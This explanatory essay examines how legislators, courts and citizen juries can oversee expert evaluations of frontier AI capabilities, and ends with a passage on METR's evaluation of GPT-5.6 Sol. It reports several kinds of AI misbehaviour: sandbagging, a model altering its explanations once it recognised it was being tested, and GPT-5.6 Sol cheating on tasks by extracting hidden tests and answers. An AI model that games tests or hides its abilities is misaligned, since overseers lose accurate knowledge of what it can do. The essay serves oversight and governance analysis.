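# How lay bodies should oversee expert evaluations of frontier AI capabilities

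## What is being evaluated, and who decides now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train such a model and then test it to find out what it can do, because they do not build its abilities one by one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that even after testing, developers sometimes do not know. A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, especially in ways that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Somebody then has to decide whether to allow further training, allow release or restrict the model.

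Specialists run these tests. The people who could decide on the public's behalf are mostly laypeople: legislators, judges, ministers, members of regulatory boards, and sometimes ordinary citizens chosen by lot. To oversee the testing, they would have to supervise work they could not do themselves and still keep the final decision, for which they answer to the public.

### From a feared harm to a decision

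Barnett and Thiergart break the usual procedure into four steps. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, try to get the model to do those tasks, and trigger some action if it succeeds, such as holding back the release. Deciding what action a score justifies takes a good deal of reasoning. Hacking is a convenient example because some of the evidence is public.

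The feared harm is that criminals or a hostile state use a model to break into a company's network and move through it to something valuable. Identifying such harms is called threat modelling. Developers now do most of it, usually in consultation with experts in the field, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of members' practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. A harm that nobody thinks of goes untested. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

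Testing a model's hacking ability on a real company would be irresponsible, so evaluators build a practice network and measure how far the model gets. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points to a practice network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. The paper considers it the best public proxy for the ability to carry out a long attack unaided, but not a direct estimate of how often real crimes would succeed. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "threat simulation" for exercises that run through large parts of an attack. Developers also use methods that require fewer resources. They may check that a new model scores below an older one they already consider safe, or test for a single skill that an attacker could not succeed without, such as laboratory technique for a biological weapon.

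The companies still do much of this testing themselves, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a small number of private third-party evaluators, among them METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government bodies, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US and the AI Security Institute in Britain. Few developers take part in this outside testing, and they do so voluntarily.

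Whoever runs the test has to get the model to perform as well as it can, which evaluators call elicitation. They vary the prompts, supply tools, and allow more time and computing power. They may also need a version of the model without its safety training, because a model that refuses to attack the practice network scores the same as one that cannot. Developers have a large advantage because they own the model and the computers. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that outside assessors put in only a fraction of the effort of the most sophisticated internal teams.

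Out comes a score: say, the average number of steps completed. Getting from there to danger in the world takes a further chain of estimates, which the developer's staff usually make. Anterola and colleagues write the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm that a successful one does. An attack succeeds only if every phase succeeds, so P is itself a product: the chance of getting through each phase, given that the earlier ones worked, multiplied together. Small gains in reliability therefore matter a lot. An attacker with a 95% chance at each of 32 steps completes the whole sequence about one time in five. At 99% per step it is nearly three times in four. To find what a model adds, one works out the harm with and without AI, takes the difference, sums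 over the kinds of attack, and scales the result by how freely people can get at the model.

Nobody knows most of these quantities well, and Anterola and colleagues say that their own values are illustrative. They put the harm from cybercrime without AI at about $500 billion a year, from an estimate with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. An analyst who started from the reported losses would use a figure about one-thirtieth as large, but the score from the practice network would be the same.

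The next step is comparison with a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or authority says it will add safeguards, restrict access or stop. Developers have written most thresholds themselves, and these differ. OpenAI has two for hacking. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Google DeepMind instead defines its threshold by consequences. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no threshold for hacking. Anterola and colleagues, who compared the wording in July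 2026, note that the same model could cross OpenAI's High threshold but not DeepMind's.

The wording also tends to leave out who is using the model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) observes that a threshold for automating attacks may not specify whether the user is a novice or an expert. Most company policies also compare a new model with earlier AI systems, so each release may look only a little more dangerous than the last.

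The developer makes the decision, but it is harder to establish who inside the company makes it. Stelling and colleagues found that most policies use phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and that it is not clear who has the last word or a veto.

### How a test can mislead

Passing a test shows that a model can do the task, but failing shows much less, because the fault may lie with the evaluators. If a model gets stuck at step 12 of 32, it may be unable to go further, or it may only have needed better tools and another hundred attempts, which a patient criminal could supply after release. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to deal with this problem when the worry is misuse by people, provided they get more access to the model than the public will have. When the worry is a model acting on its own, evaluators have no human attacker to match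 and must find the true limit of the model's abilities. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart saw no clear way to show that anyone had found that limit.

The tasks can also be flawed. Once strong models solve nearly all of them, the score no longer distinguishes those models and gives only a lower bound on what they can do. Developers then typically write harder versions, according to the Frontier Model Forum. If there are only a handful of tasks, one lucky run can change the result, and evaluators may disagree about which runs to count, as the dispute over METR's score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed. A low score on a proxy task is reassuring only if a model would have to master that task to cause the harm, with no other route to it. Tests made of a single prompt can also miss what a model does as a conversation develops, according to a November 2026 Anthropic paper described by Business Standard.

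Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Specialists call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's ability to evade oversight, the model began to recognise that testers were watching and altered its explanations to suit the study. That result concerns how the model explained its reasoning, not how it scored on hacking. But every comparison with a threshold assumes that the model behaves roughly the same in the test as outside it, and OpenAI's staff had reason to doubt that here.

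Evaluators often cannot give a yes or no answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed. How to respond to that uncertainty depends on how much risk people are willing to bear. Outsiders who want to check such an announcement may find little information. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a review that compared companies' model reports with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, and found that none met it.

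### Lay bodies and what they could do

A lay body is a group that makes or reviews a decision and whose members hold their seats for reasons other than expertise in the matter assessed. A judge, for example, is an expert in law but not in malware. Voters elect some lay bodies, such as parliaments and city councils. Others are chosen by lot, such as a citizens' assembly, which mirrors the population, hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations, or a citizens' jury, which is a smaller version. Governments appoint lay members to regulators. Courts act as lay bodies whenever a case depends on technical evidence, and company boards usually do when they approve a product, though directors answer first to shareholders and then to the public.

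There are five things that such a body could do, and they call for quite different amounts of technical knowledge.

1. It could set the acceptable risk, meaning how much harm, at what probability, the public should bear for the sake of the benefits. Companies are vague about this: all twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored below 25% on defining it. Legislators in California and New York have made a start. Anterola and colleagues summarise their definition of a catastrophic risk as one that contributes materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. The definition gives a size of harm and no probability.

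2. It could commission the tests: choose which harms to look at, pick the evaluators, and secure access and money for them. At present developers mostly do the choosing, even when they let outsiders in, as OpenAI did in November 2026 when it signed up four assessors to work with its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

3. It could question the evaluators. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and to have outside experts review the list. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends a record of who ran a test, what access they had, whether anyone managed their conflicts of interest, and what others can inspect. A layperson could get a fair way with both documents.

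4. It could take the decision to release, restrict or stop. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed an international authority on the model of drug regulation, to which companies would submit evidence of benefits and possible damage before release, as Libnanews, in *AI: Hinton calls for pre-distribution controls*, reported in November 2026. Weighing benefits against damage is only partly technical work, so it would matter a great deal who sat on such an authority.

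5. It could review the decision afterwards, as courts and legislative inquiries do. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general spoke of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court may now have to weigh that claim.

### The mandate and the means to check

The specialists who understand the tests, such as the safety staff at OpenAI and METR, were not elected and cannot be voted out. Legislators answer to voters but cannot repeat the tests, because they have no copy of the model and no team to spend weeks on elicitation. If they doubt a score, they have to ask another specialist.

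On 2 June 2026, US President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability and has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

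Ten days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Accounts of the reason for the ban differ. According to *Reauthorized*, in the newsletter AI Central, Amazon researchers had reported a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) instead cites suspicions that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos 5. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts Anthropic's objection that a narrow potential jailbreak was no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people used. AI Central reports that Anthropic then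 spent two weeks showing that the same jailbreak worked on three other models, two of them from competitors.

On 30 June the department lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his side had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. That wording seems inconsistent with an order that disclaimed any licence. Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on releases of future models, according to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) counts the episode as part of a shift towards "ad hoc government control". Anthropic's evidence may well have been sound, since comparison with models already on the market is a standard method. But a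 public official had acted on a contested technical finding without a settled procedure for checking it, and the company, which had the most to gain, supplied the tests that helped to change his mind.

The executive order avoids that trouble by giving the judgement to specialists, but this puts it out of public view. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive on Congress's behalf. She also expected freedom-of-information requests to yield nothing, but the government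 handed over 132 pages of records after the group Protect Democracy sued. The White House finalised the voluntary framework by early August, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought the records revealed the framework only "very partly".

Congress may soon want more say. Wiblin, who argues for stronger rules in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He also sees signs that large majorities in the Congress elected in November 2026 might support mandatory reporting of AI incidents to Congress. Members would then regularly receive technical claims from companies and evaluators and have to decide which to believe.

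## How people without expertise can judge experts

A member of Congress who gets two conflicting reports on an AI model cannot test the model to see which is right. Most people likewise cannot check most of what they believe, and philosophers have long argued over whether such beliefs can be rational. Their answers bear on what a lay body can do with an evaluator's report, though few of them had AI in mind.

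### The case for deferring

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) starts from beliefs he holds without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He has not done the studies and lacks the training to do them, but he thinks the belief is still rational. He argues that if A has good reasons to believe something, and B has good reasons to believe that A has them, then B has good reasons to believe it too. B's evidence is that A has carried out the necessary inquiry. Anyone who rejects this has to say that a large share of beliefs in any complex society are irrational, and that people become less rational as their society learns more.

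Hardwig argues that a layperson "cannot rationally refuse to defer" to the experts he acknowledges, because a person who insisted on thinking for himself about everything would end up with crude and untested beliefs. The layperson may think of a devastating objection, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is devastating. The philosopher Grundmann goes further and holds that once we learn what an authority believes, we should stop counting our own reasoning on the question as evidence at all. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) quotes and criticises the passage in which he says this. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, agrees with Hardwig that people depend on experts but argues that the layperson has some evidence of his own.

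Hardwig limits his argument to claims for which there is evidence. "The model completed 14 of the 32 steps" is such a claim, but "the public should accept the risk" mostly is not. He also points out that a chain of trust has to end with somebody who has the evidence. A senator may trust an aide, who trusts a government institute, which trusts a developer's report. The senator is then relying on the developer's staff to have got the model's best performance, and the aide and the institute add no evidence.

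### Choosing between two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes up the conflicts between experts that Hardwig leaves as a practical problem for later. He asks how a novice who remains a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls settling the issue oneself "extremely unpromising", because the experts have the advantage of training. Goldman therefore proposes that the novice judge the experts instead, just as a juror who did not see a crime can still find out whether each eyewitness was there and has good eyesight. He suggests five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

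A novice usually cannot check an expert's premises, or how well they support the conclusion, but can watch two experts argue. Goldman counts it as some sign of greater expertise if one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. He gives much less weight to speed and polish, since a well-coached witness has both. A lay board could compare how experts answer objections by hearing a developer's safety staff together with a critic. But the critic may never have had proper access to the model, so silence on a technical point might show only that the developer did not let the critic look.

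Agreement among experts seems like better evidence, and Goldman shows with some simple probability theory when it is. Suppose evaluator X reports that a model is below a dangerous threshold, and call that claim H. How far the report should move the novice depends on this ratio:

P(X reports H | H is true) / P(X reports H | H is false)

If evaluator Y then reports the same thing, the novice should multiply by a further ratio:

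P(Y reports H | X reports H, and H is true) / P(Y reports H | X reports H, and H is false)

If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the ratio of those two probabilities is one, and Y's agreement adds no evidence that X is right. This is true even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, as long as the rate is 40% in both cases.

A hypothetical example shows how much a second evaluator's independence matters. Suppose evaluator X reports "below the threshold" for 90% of the models that are below it and 30% of those that are not. A novice who started at even odds should be 75% confident that a model is below the threshold after X reports that it is. If a second, equally accurate evaluator works independently and reports the same, the novice's confidence should rise to 90%. If the second evaluator instead reads X's results and endorses them 95% of the time,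 whether or not they are correct, the endorsement should leave the novice's confidence at 75%.

There are few AI evaluators, and their findings can easily depend on one another. They may run the same public benchmark, or use tools and prompts that the developer supplied. If the model underperforms on purpose, it may do so for all of them. Five reports might then deserve little more weight than one. Even without understanding the tests, a lay body can ask who wrote the tasks, who ran them, and what each team tried that the others had not. Goldman adds that a reviewer who starts from another expert's work can still contribute, provided he looks for flaws that expert never considered.

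Goldman treats credentials as a special case of agreement among experts, because certifying bodies award them to people who have mastered what the certifiers believe. Their value as evidence therefore depends on the expertise of the profession that awards them. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who doubted the expertise of mental health professionals despite their many qualifications. Capability evaluation is too new to have a long-established licence, and a qualification in one part of the work is little evidence of competence in the rest. A virologist may know what makes a pathogen dangerous but have no idea whether an evaluator has elicited a model's capabilities properly.

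An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap does not prove that sponsorship distorted the conclusions, since companies may fund more promising drugs, but a novice would be foolish to ignore it. Goldman also mentions expert witnesses whom the defence hires regularly and whose future work depends on how they testify. An outside evaluator of AI has a similar conflict of interest even if the developer pays nothing, because access is voluntary and an evaluator who embarrasses a company may not get the next model.

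An organisation that raises money to study dangerous AI also has some reason to find danger, and Goldman notes that a whole research community may overstate its evidence to attract funding. A novice who discounted everyone with an interest might have nobody left to listen to. Holst and Molander add, in *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise*, that an expert with a stake in a claim may still be right, while a disinterested one may know very little.

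Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. Few people today could say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have a special way of knowing, and novices can see this without learning astronomy. They can then extend some trust to people whom that expert has trained or recommends.

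The evaluators' most important claims are hard to check in this way. Suppose they approve 20 models and no disaster follows. If each release carried a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of that clean record would be 82%, and at 5% it would still be about 36%. So the record barely distinguishes good evaluators from careless ones. Smaller predictions would be more informative. For example, an evaluator could predict that the public will not get the model past step 12 of the practice attack within three months of release, and anyone could check the prediction later.

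### Anderson's tests

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, turns the same idea into a procedure for citizens. She assumes they have a high school education and access to the web. They first judge the expertise, honesty and responsibility of the people making a claim, then look for a consensus among those they find trustworthy.

She ranks expertise on eight levels, from laypeople through scientists in other fields to active researchers in the field and finally its leaders. The weight people should give to testimony rises steeply near the top. Citation counts, grants and prizes identify people at the upper levels, but these take years to accumulate, so the ranking is harder to apply in a new field. The person who knows most about a particular model probably works for the company that built it, so a lay body that relied on the ranking alone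 would keep choosing the developer's staff.

Anderson's warning signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, cherry-picked data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. Only someone who knows what else the evaluators tried can spot cherry-picking, so a lay body would want a list of every test they ran, including those left out of the published report.

Her signs of irresponsibility are more interesting, because people can often spot them without technical knowledge. One sign is repeating a claim after others have refuted it, without answering the refutation. In her example, a denier of evolution says that there are no transitional fossils, a palaeontologist describes a series of whale ancestors, and the denier repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can still see that he has not answered. The test also works well for AI. If critics say that an evaluation allowed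 too few attempts and the company answers only that its evaluation was rigorous, the board can treat that answer as a sign of irresponsibility.

Another warning sign is refusing to share data "for no good reason". Evaluators of biological risks often have a good reason, because their test tasks could help an attacker. Publishing any test also lets developers train models to pass it. A layperson cannot tell from a redacted page whether the evaluator is being prudent or evasive. The best remedy is probably a reviewer with security clearance and no ties to the developer, who reads everything and reports publicly on whether the secrecy was necessary.

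The consensus test is the part of Anderson's procedure that is hardest to apply to AI evaluations. She finds it easy to apply to climate change, where Wikipedia led her to a survey of the scientific literature in which 75% of papers endorsed or took for granted that humans are warming the planet, 25% took no position and none disagreed. Where no consensus exists yet, she advises laypeople to suspend judgement. That is sensible for a private citizen with a passing interest. A regulator facing a release date can suspend judgement about the danger, but it can't avoid the decision, because doing nothing either lets the release go ahead or holds it up, depending on the rules. In a field without consensus, the choice of default may matter more than any assessment of the experts, and laypeople can make that choice without technical training.

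Anderson distinguishes the ability to judge experts from the inclination to do so. She blames the lack of inclination on irresponsible media, social circles divided by political party, and a tendency to distrust experts whose findings clash with one's values. A small body that hears evidence together over several days is more likely to avoid these problems than the general public, though its members still bring their values with them.

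### Citizens choose the aims

In *Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens* (2012), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano gives citizens a more active part than deciding whom to believe. They choose which aims society should pursue and how to weigh them against each other, while experts and officials work out the means. People can know what they care about without understanding malware. Holst and Molander explain that expertise also acts as a "filter" in this scheme, keeping policies from resting on factual claims that fail scrutiny.

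The arrangement requires experts to pursue the aims that citizens chose, not their own, and to be good at finding the means. Citizens also need a way to tell whether experts meet both requirements, which brings back Goldman's problem. For frontier AI, the requirement about aims is currently the most doubtful, because the people who choose the tests and interpret the scores mostly work for companies, which have aims of their own.

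The aims also have to be precise enough to guide anyone. In Holst and Molander's example of regulating a toxin, somebody must decide which effects count, how to weigh health against cost, and how much evidence is enough, which depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. After that, measuring the effects becomes a fairly technical job. If citizens ask only that AI should not cause catastrophic harm, they leave nearly all of those choices to the evaluators. They would leave far fewer if they asked for "no more than a one in ten thousand chance per year that this model contributes to fifty deaths", although an evaluator might have to reply that no existing test can establish this.

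Experts can help with the aims too. Contrary to a common view, Holst and Molander argue that moral expertise exists. Someone who has spent years on ethical arguments can clarify a value, or show what follows from it, better than most people. Holst and Molander insist that this skill gives the expert no higher moral status. A philosopher's advice on acceptable risk raises the same question of trust as a virologist's advice on pathogens.

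### Making experts answer for their work

Holst and Molander think the practical task is to design institutions that make experts accountable, and they propose mechanisms of three kinds.

- Rules about conduct can require experts to give explicit arguments and publish their background material. Officials can exclude people with a stake in the matter, and stop reappointing those who do sloppy work.
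- Experts can be made to defend their judgements before several audiences: their peers, other disciplines, civil servants, the legislature and the public. They should explain their critical assumptions, present alternative models and say what they do not know.
- The conditions of the work matter as well. A lone expert tends to look for arguments that confirm what he already thinks. Teams do better, but only if their members think differently, since a uniform group can slide into groupthink.

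For a hacking evaluation, the last point suggests supplementing the AI specialists with criminologists and people who defend real networks. They would be more likely to notice if an attacker had an easier route than the one tested.

Holst and Molander acknowledge that publicity can make experts' discussions worse, and that some scholars want those discussions kept confidential. There is also evidence that non-experts pay less attention to the quality of an argument when an expert makes it, because they assume the expert knows the subject. More hearings might therefore increase deference to experts, unless someone at the hearing can ask difficult follow-up questions.

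Experts can disagree even when all of them have done good work, because careful people can weigh mixed evidence differently. They may also be answering from within different fields. *Expertise, Policy-making and Democracy* (Christensen, Holst and Molander, 2022) describes how epidemiologists wanted to ban mass demonstrations during the coronavirus pandemic because they might spread the disease, while legal scholars defended the right to hold them. The book also mentions advisers to the British government whom critics accused of recommending what they thought politicians wanted. A lay body has to find out which kind of disagreement it is facing, and it could reasonably start by asking each side what result would change its mind.

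Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak argue that experts must eventually answer to amateurs. *Why the Experts Should Answer to the Amateurs* (Harrison, 2024) recounts their reasoning, which starts from the premise that everyone in an organisation should answer to somebody. If experts answered only to better experts, each layer would need another above it, without end. If the people at the top reviewed one another instead, they could collude, as Caesar, Pompey and Crassus could in Rome. They conclude that the only way out is to let non-experts, such as voters, judge the experts.

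This fits with Hardwig better than it first appears, because lay people can depend on experts for evidence and still be the people to whom those experts must finally answer. Bendor and Swistak's argument shows that amateurs need the last word, but not that they will use it well. Bendor argues that people can tell success from failure in fields with plenty of accurate data, such as baseball and drug development, but frontier AI evaluation does not yet have such data on the most important harms.

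### Putting the disagreement on trial

Lawyers deal with conflicting experts by having them argue before a third party. In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz suggested doing the same for science in *Proposal for an Institution for Scientific Judgment*. Advocates would present opposite sides of a disputed technical question to a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields, who could follow the evidence but had taken no part in the dispute. The panel would publish what it took the facts to be but make no recommendation, because Kantrowitz wanted to keep the facts separate from the political choice. His idea became known as a science court.

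In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), Zeynep Pamuk revives the science court with a jury of citizens. Experts still argue against each other, but the jury considers a question of policy as well as fact. Pamuk does not think scientists can remove every value judgement from their findings, so she wants citizens to hear the disagreement itself. The French climate convention of 2019, which brought together 150 citizens chosen by lot, offers some support for her approach. Ter-Minassian (2025) reports in *Democratizing AI Governance* that members sometimes felt the experts were steering them. In an adversarial hearing, each expert at least faces another who wants to expose his assumptions.

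For AI evaluations, Kantrowitz's judges would be better at detecting bad elicitation, while Pamuk's jury would have the better claim to decide how much remaining doubt is acceptable. Neutral judges might be scarce because developers employ so many of the people who know the methods. With a jury, two-sided hearings can make a lopsided question look balanced, and a developer could prepare its case with far more staff, money and access than its critics. Combining the two designs seems better. A technical panel could publish where the parties agree and disagree, and a citizen jury could then hear them argue over the disagreements. The jury would also need the power to order another test, because it would otherwise have to choose between two inadequate reports.

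### What judges understood

Courts already use lay gatekeepers, and there is evidence about how well they understand the job. From 1923, many American courts followed the Frye test, which Goldman describes as requiring a scientific method to have "gained general acceptance" in its field before a court would hear testimony based on it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to consider whether the method could be tested and proved wrong, its known error rate, whether it had been peer reviewed, and whether the field accepted it. No single criterion was decisive. Many states later adopted similar standards.

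In *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Sophia Gatowski and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of 400 state court judges what the criteria for admitting scientific evidence meant and how they would apply them. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to being proved wrong, and only 4% of error rates. The judges gave the most weight to general acceptance.

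This is discouraging, although the survey is 25 years old and measured whether judges could explain the criteria, not whether they let bad evidence into court. Judges can assess general acceptance by asking other experts, but they need some grasp of how science works to assess error rates and falsifiability. Their trouble with those two criteria is still relevant to capability evaluations, where few methods are generally accepted and a lay body would most need to ask about error rates and falsifiability.

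It might help to ask evaluators about falsifiability in plain words, such as "What result would have led you to say that this model was dangerous?" A regulator could measure evaluators' error rate by giving them models trained to hide a particular ability and counting how many times they find it. Anyone can understand a result like "they found it in six models out of ten". The figure would have limits, because a model that learnt to hide an ability by itself might be harder to catch.

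### When nobody can check the model

All of this assumes that the experts know roughly what the model can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that oversight depends on overseers being able to evaluate a system independently, and that this gets harder as AI improves. Rost's example of a system that is easier to oversee is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It predicts only slightly better than untrained volunteers, and the main obstacle to checking it is a trade secret, so forced disclosure would remove most of the difficulty. Frontier models are harder to check because they can recognise a test and change their behaviour. Rost thinks that even full access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and training logs does not solve this problem.

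Lay bodies have never been able to check technical work directly, and have managed by checking other things. They can examine the process, including whether the evaluators had a version of the model without its safety training, and for how many days. They can look at incentives, such as whether the evaluator may publish an unfavourable result without the company's permission. When two teams disagree, a lay body can ask what further test would settle the matter, and pay for that test.

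These checks address only the gap between laypeople and experts, but Rost's argument also concerns a gap between the experts and the model.

A model could hide an ability from every team that tests it, even if the testing process looks sound, the evaluators have good incentives and their reports all agree. The experts would then lack evidence of the ability, just as lay people do, so Hardwig's argument would give no reason to defer to them.

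Experts have no special authority over how to act when nobody knows what a model can do. A lay body can refuse permission, limit who may use the model or demand that the developer be able to switch it off, all without knowing accurately what the model can do. Rost's own comparison of six governance arrangements gives this some support. He rated public justification and people's power to contest decisions as under more consistent strain than the capacity to correct or halt a system, which seemed to respond better to good institutional design. He made the ratings alone, offers them as hypotheses, and cannot tell whether the strain comes from the capability of the systems or the immaturity of the institutions. Still, his objection looks much stronger against a lay body that must certify a model as safe than against one that may say the developer has not shown that it is safe.

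### Conditions for relying on expert judgement

Taken together, these arguments suggest that expert judgement can properly inform a lay decision when:

1. The lay body has set the acceptable risk, and what happens by default if the evidence is unclear, before it sees the results.
2. Somebody in the chain of trust has examined the model directly, with enough access and time to support the claim.
3. At least two teams have reached their conclusions by partly independent routes, and the lay body knows what those routes were.
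4. The evaluators can deliver bad news without losing money or future access.
5. A competent critic has seen the same evidence and has argued the other side in front of the lay body.
6. The evaluators say how often their methods miss things, and make some predictions that outsiders can check later.
7. The lay body can order more work or refuse permission, and has to give its reasons in public.

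## Judgements inside a capability score: METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 the evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and produced three scores. The highest was more than twenty times the lowest, and METR did not endorse any of them. All three came from the same test runs and differed only in how METR treated the runs in which the model had cheated. To interpret the scores, a lay body would first need to know what METR measures.

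### How METR measures a time horizon

METR expresses a model's ability as a length of time. The 2025 paper that introduced the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon has roughly an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though it may finish in minutes. The hours measure how difficult the work is, not how long the model can run by itself.

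METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR assembles self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a computer can mark. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do them as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it relies on estimates. It then runs the model several times on each task, records each run as a pass or a fail, and fits a curve to the results:

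P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If h were four hours and β were 1, the model would have an 80% chance at a one-hour task and a 20% chance at a sixteen-hour task. A computer finds the values of h and β that best fit the observed passes and failures.

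A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the dangerous task resembles those in the first group, 50% greatly understates the model's chance of completing it.

Each step involves choices. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve, and reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on the full set of tasks but just over 7 on those that METR keeps private. Few laypeople would guess that a better performance could lower the score. But when METR counted the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as passes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper.

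METR publishes wide margins of error, which readers often ignore. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the measure's main authors admits in a note on its limitations (METR, 2026) to having no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

The rate of improvement is much more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for people's failed attempts, however, raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. This is a problem for anyone deciding on a release, because they need to know about one model and have less use for the trend.

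The test's tasks were also becoming too short to measure the best models. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but none of them takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR considers any horizon the suite puts above 16 hours unreliable. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

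### Three scores from the same runs

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the older suite. In *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, METR (2026) reports that it detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model put code into its interim submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

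| How METR treats the runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
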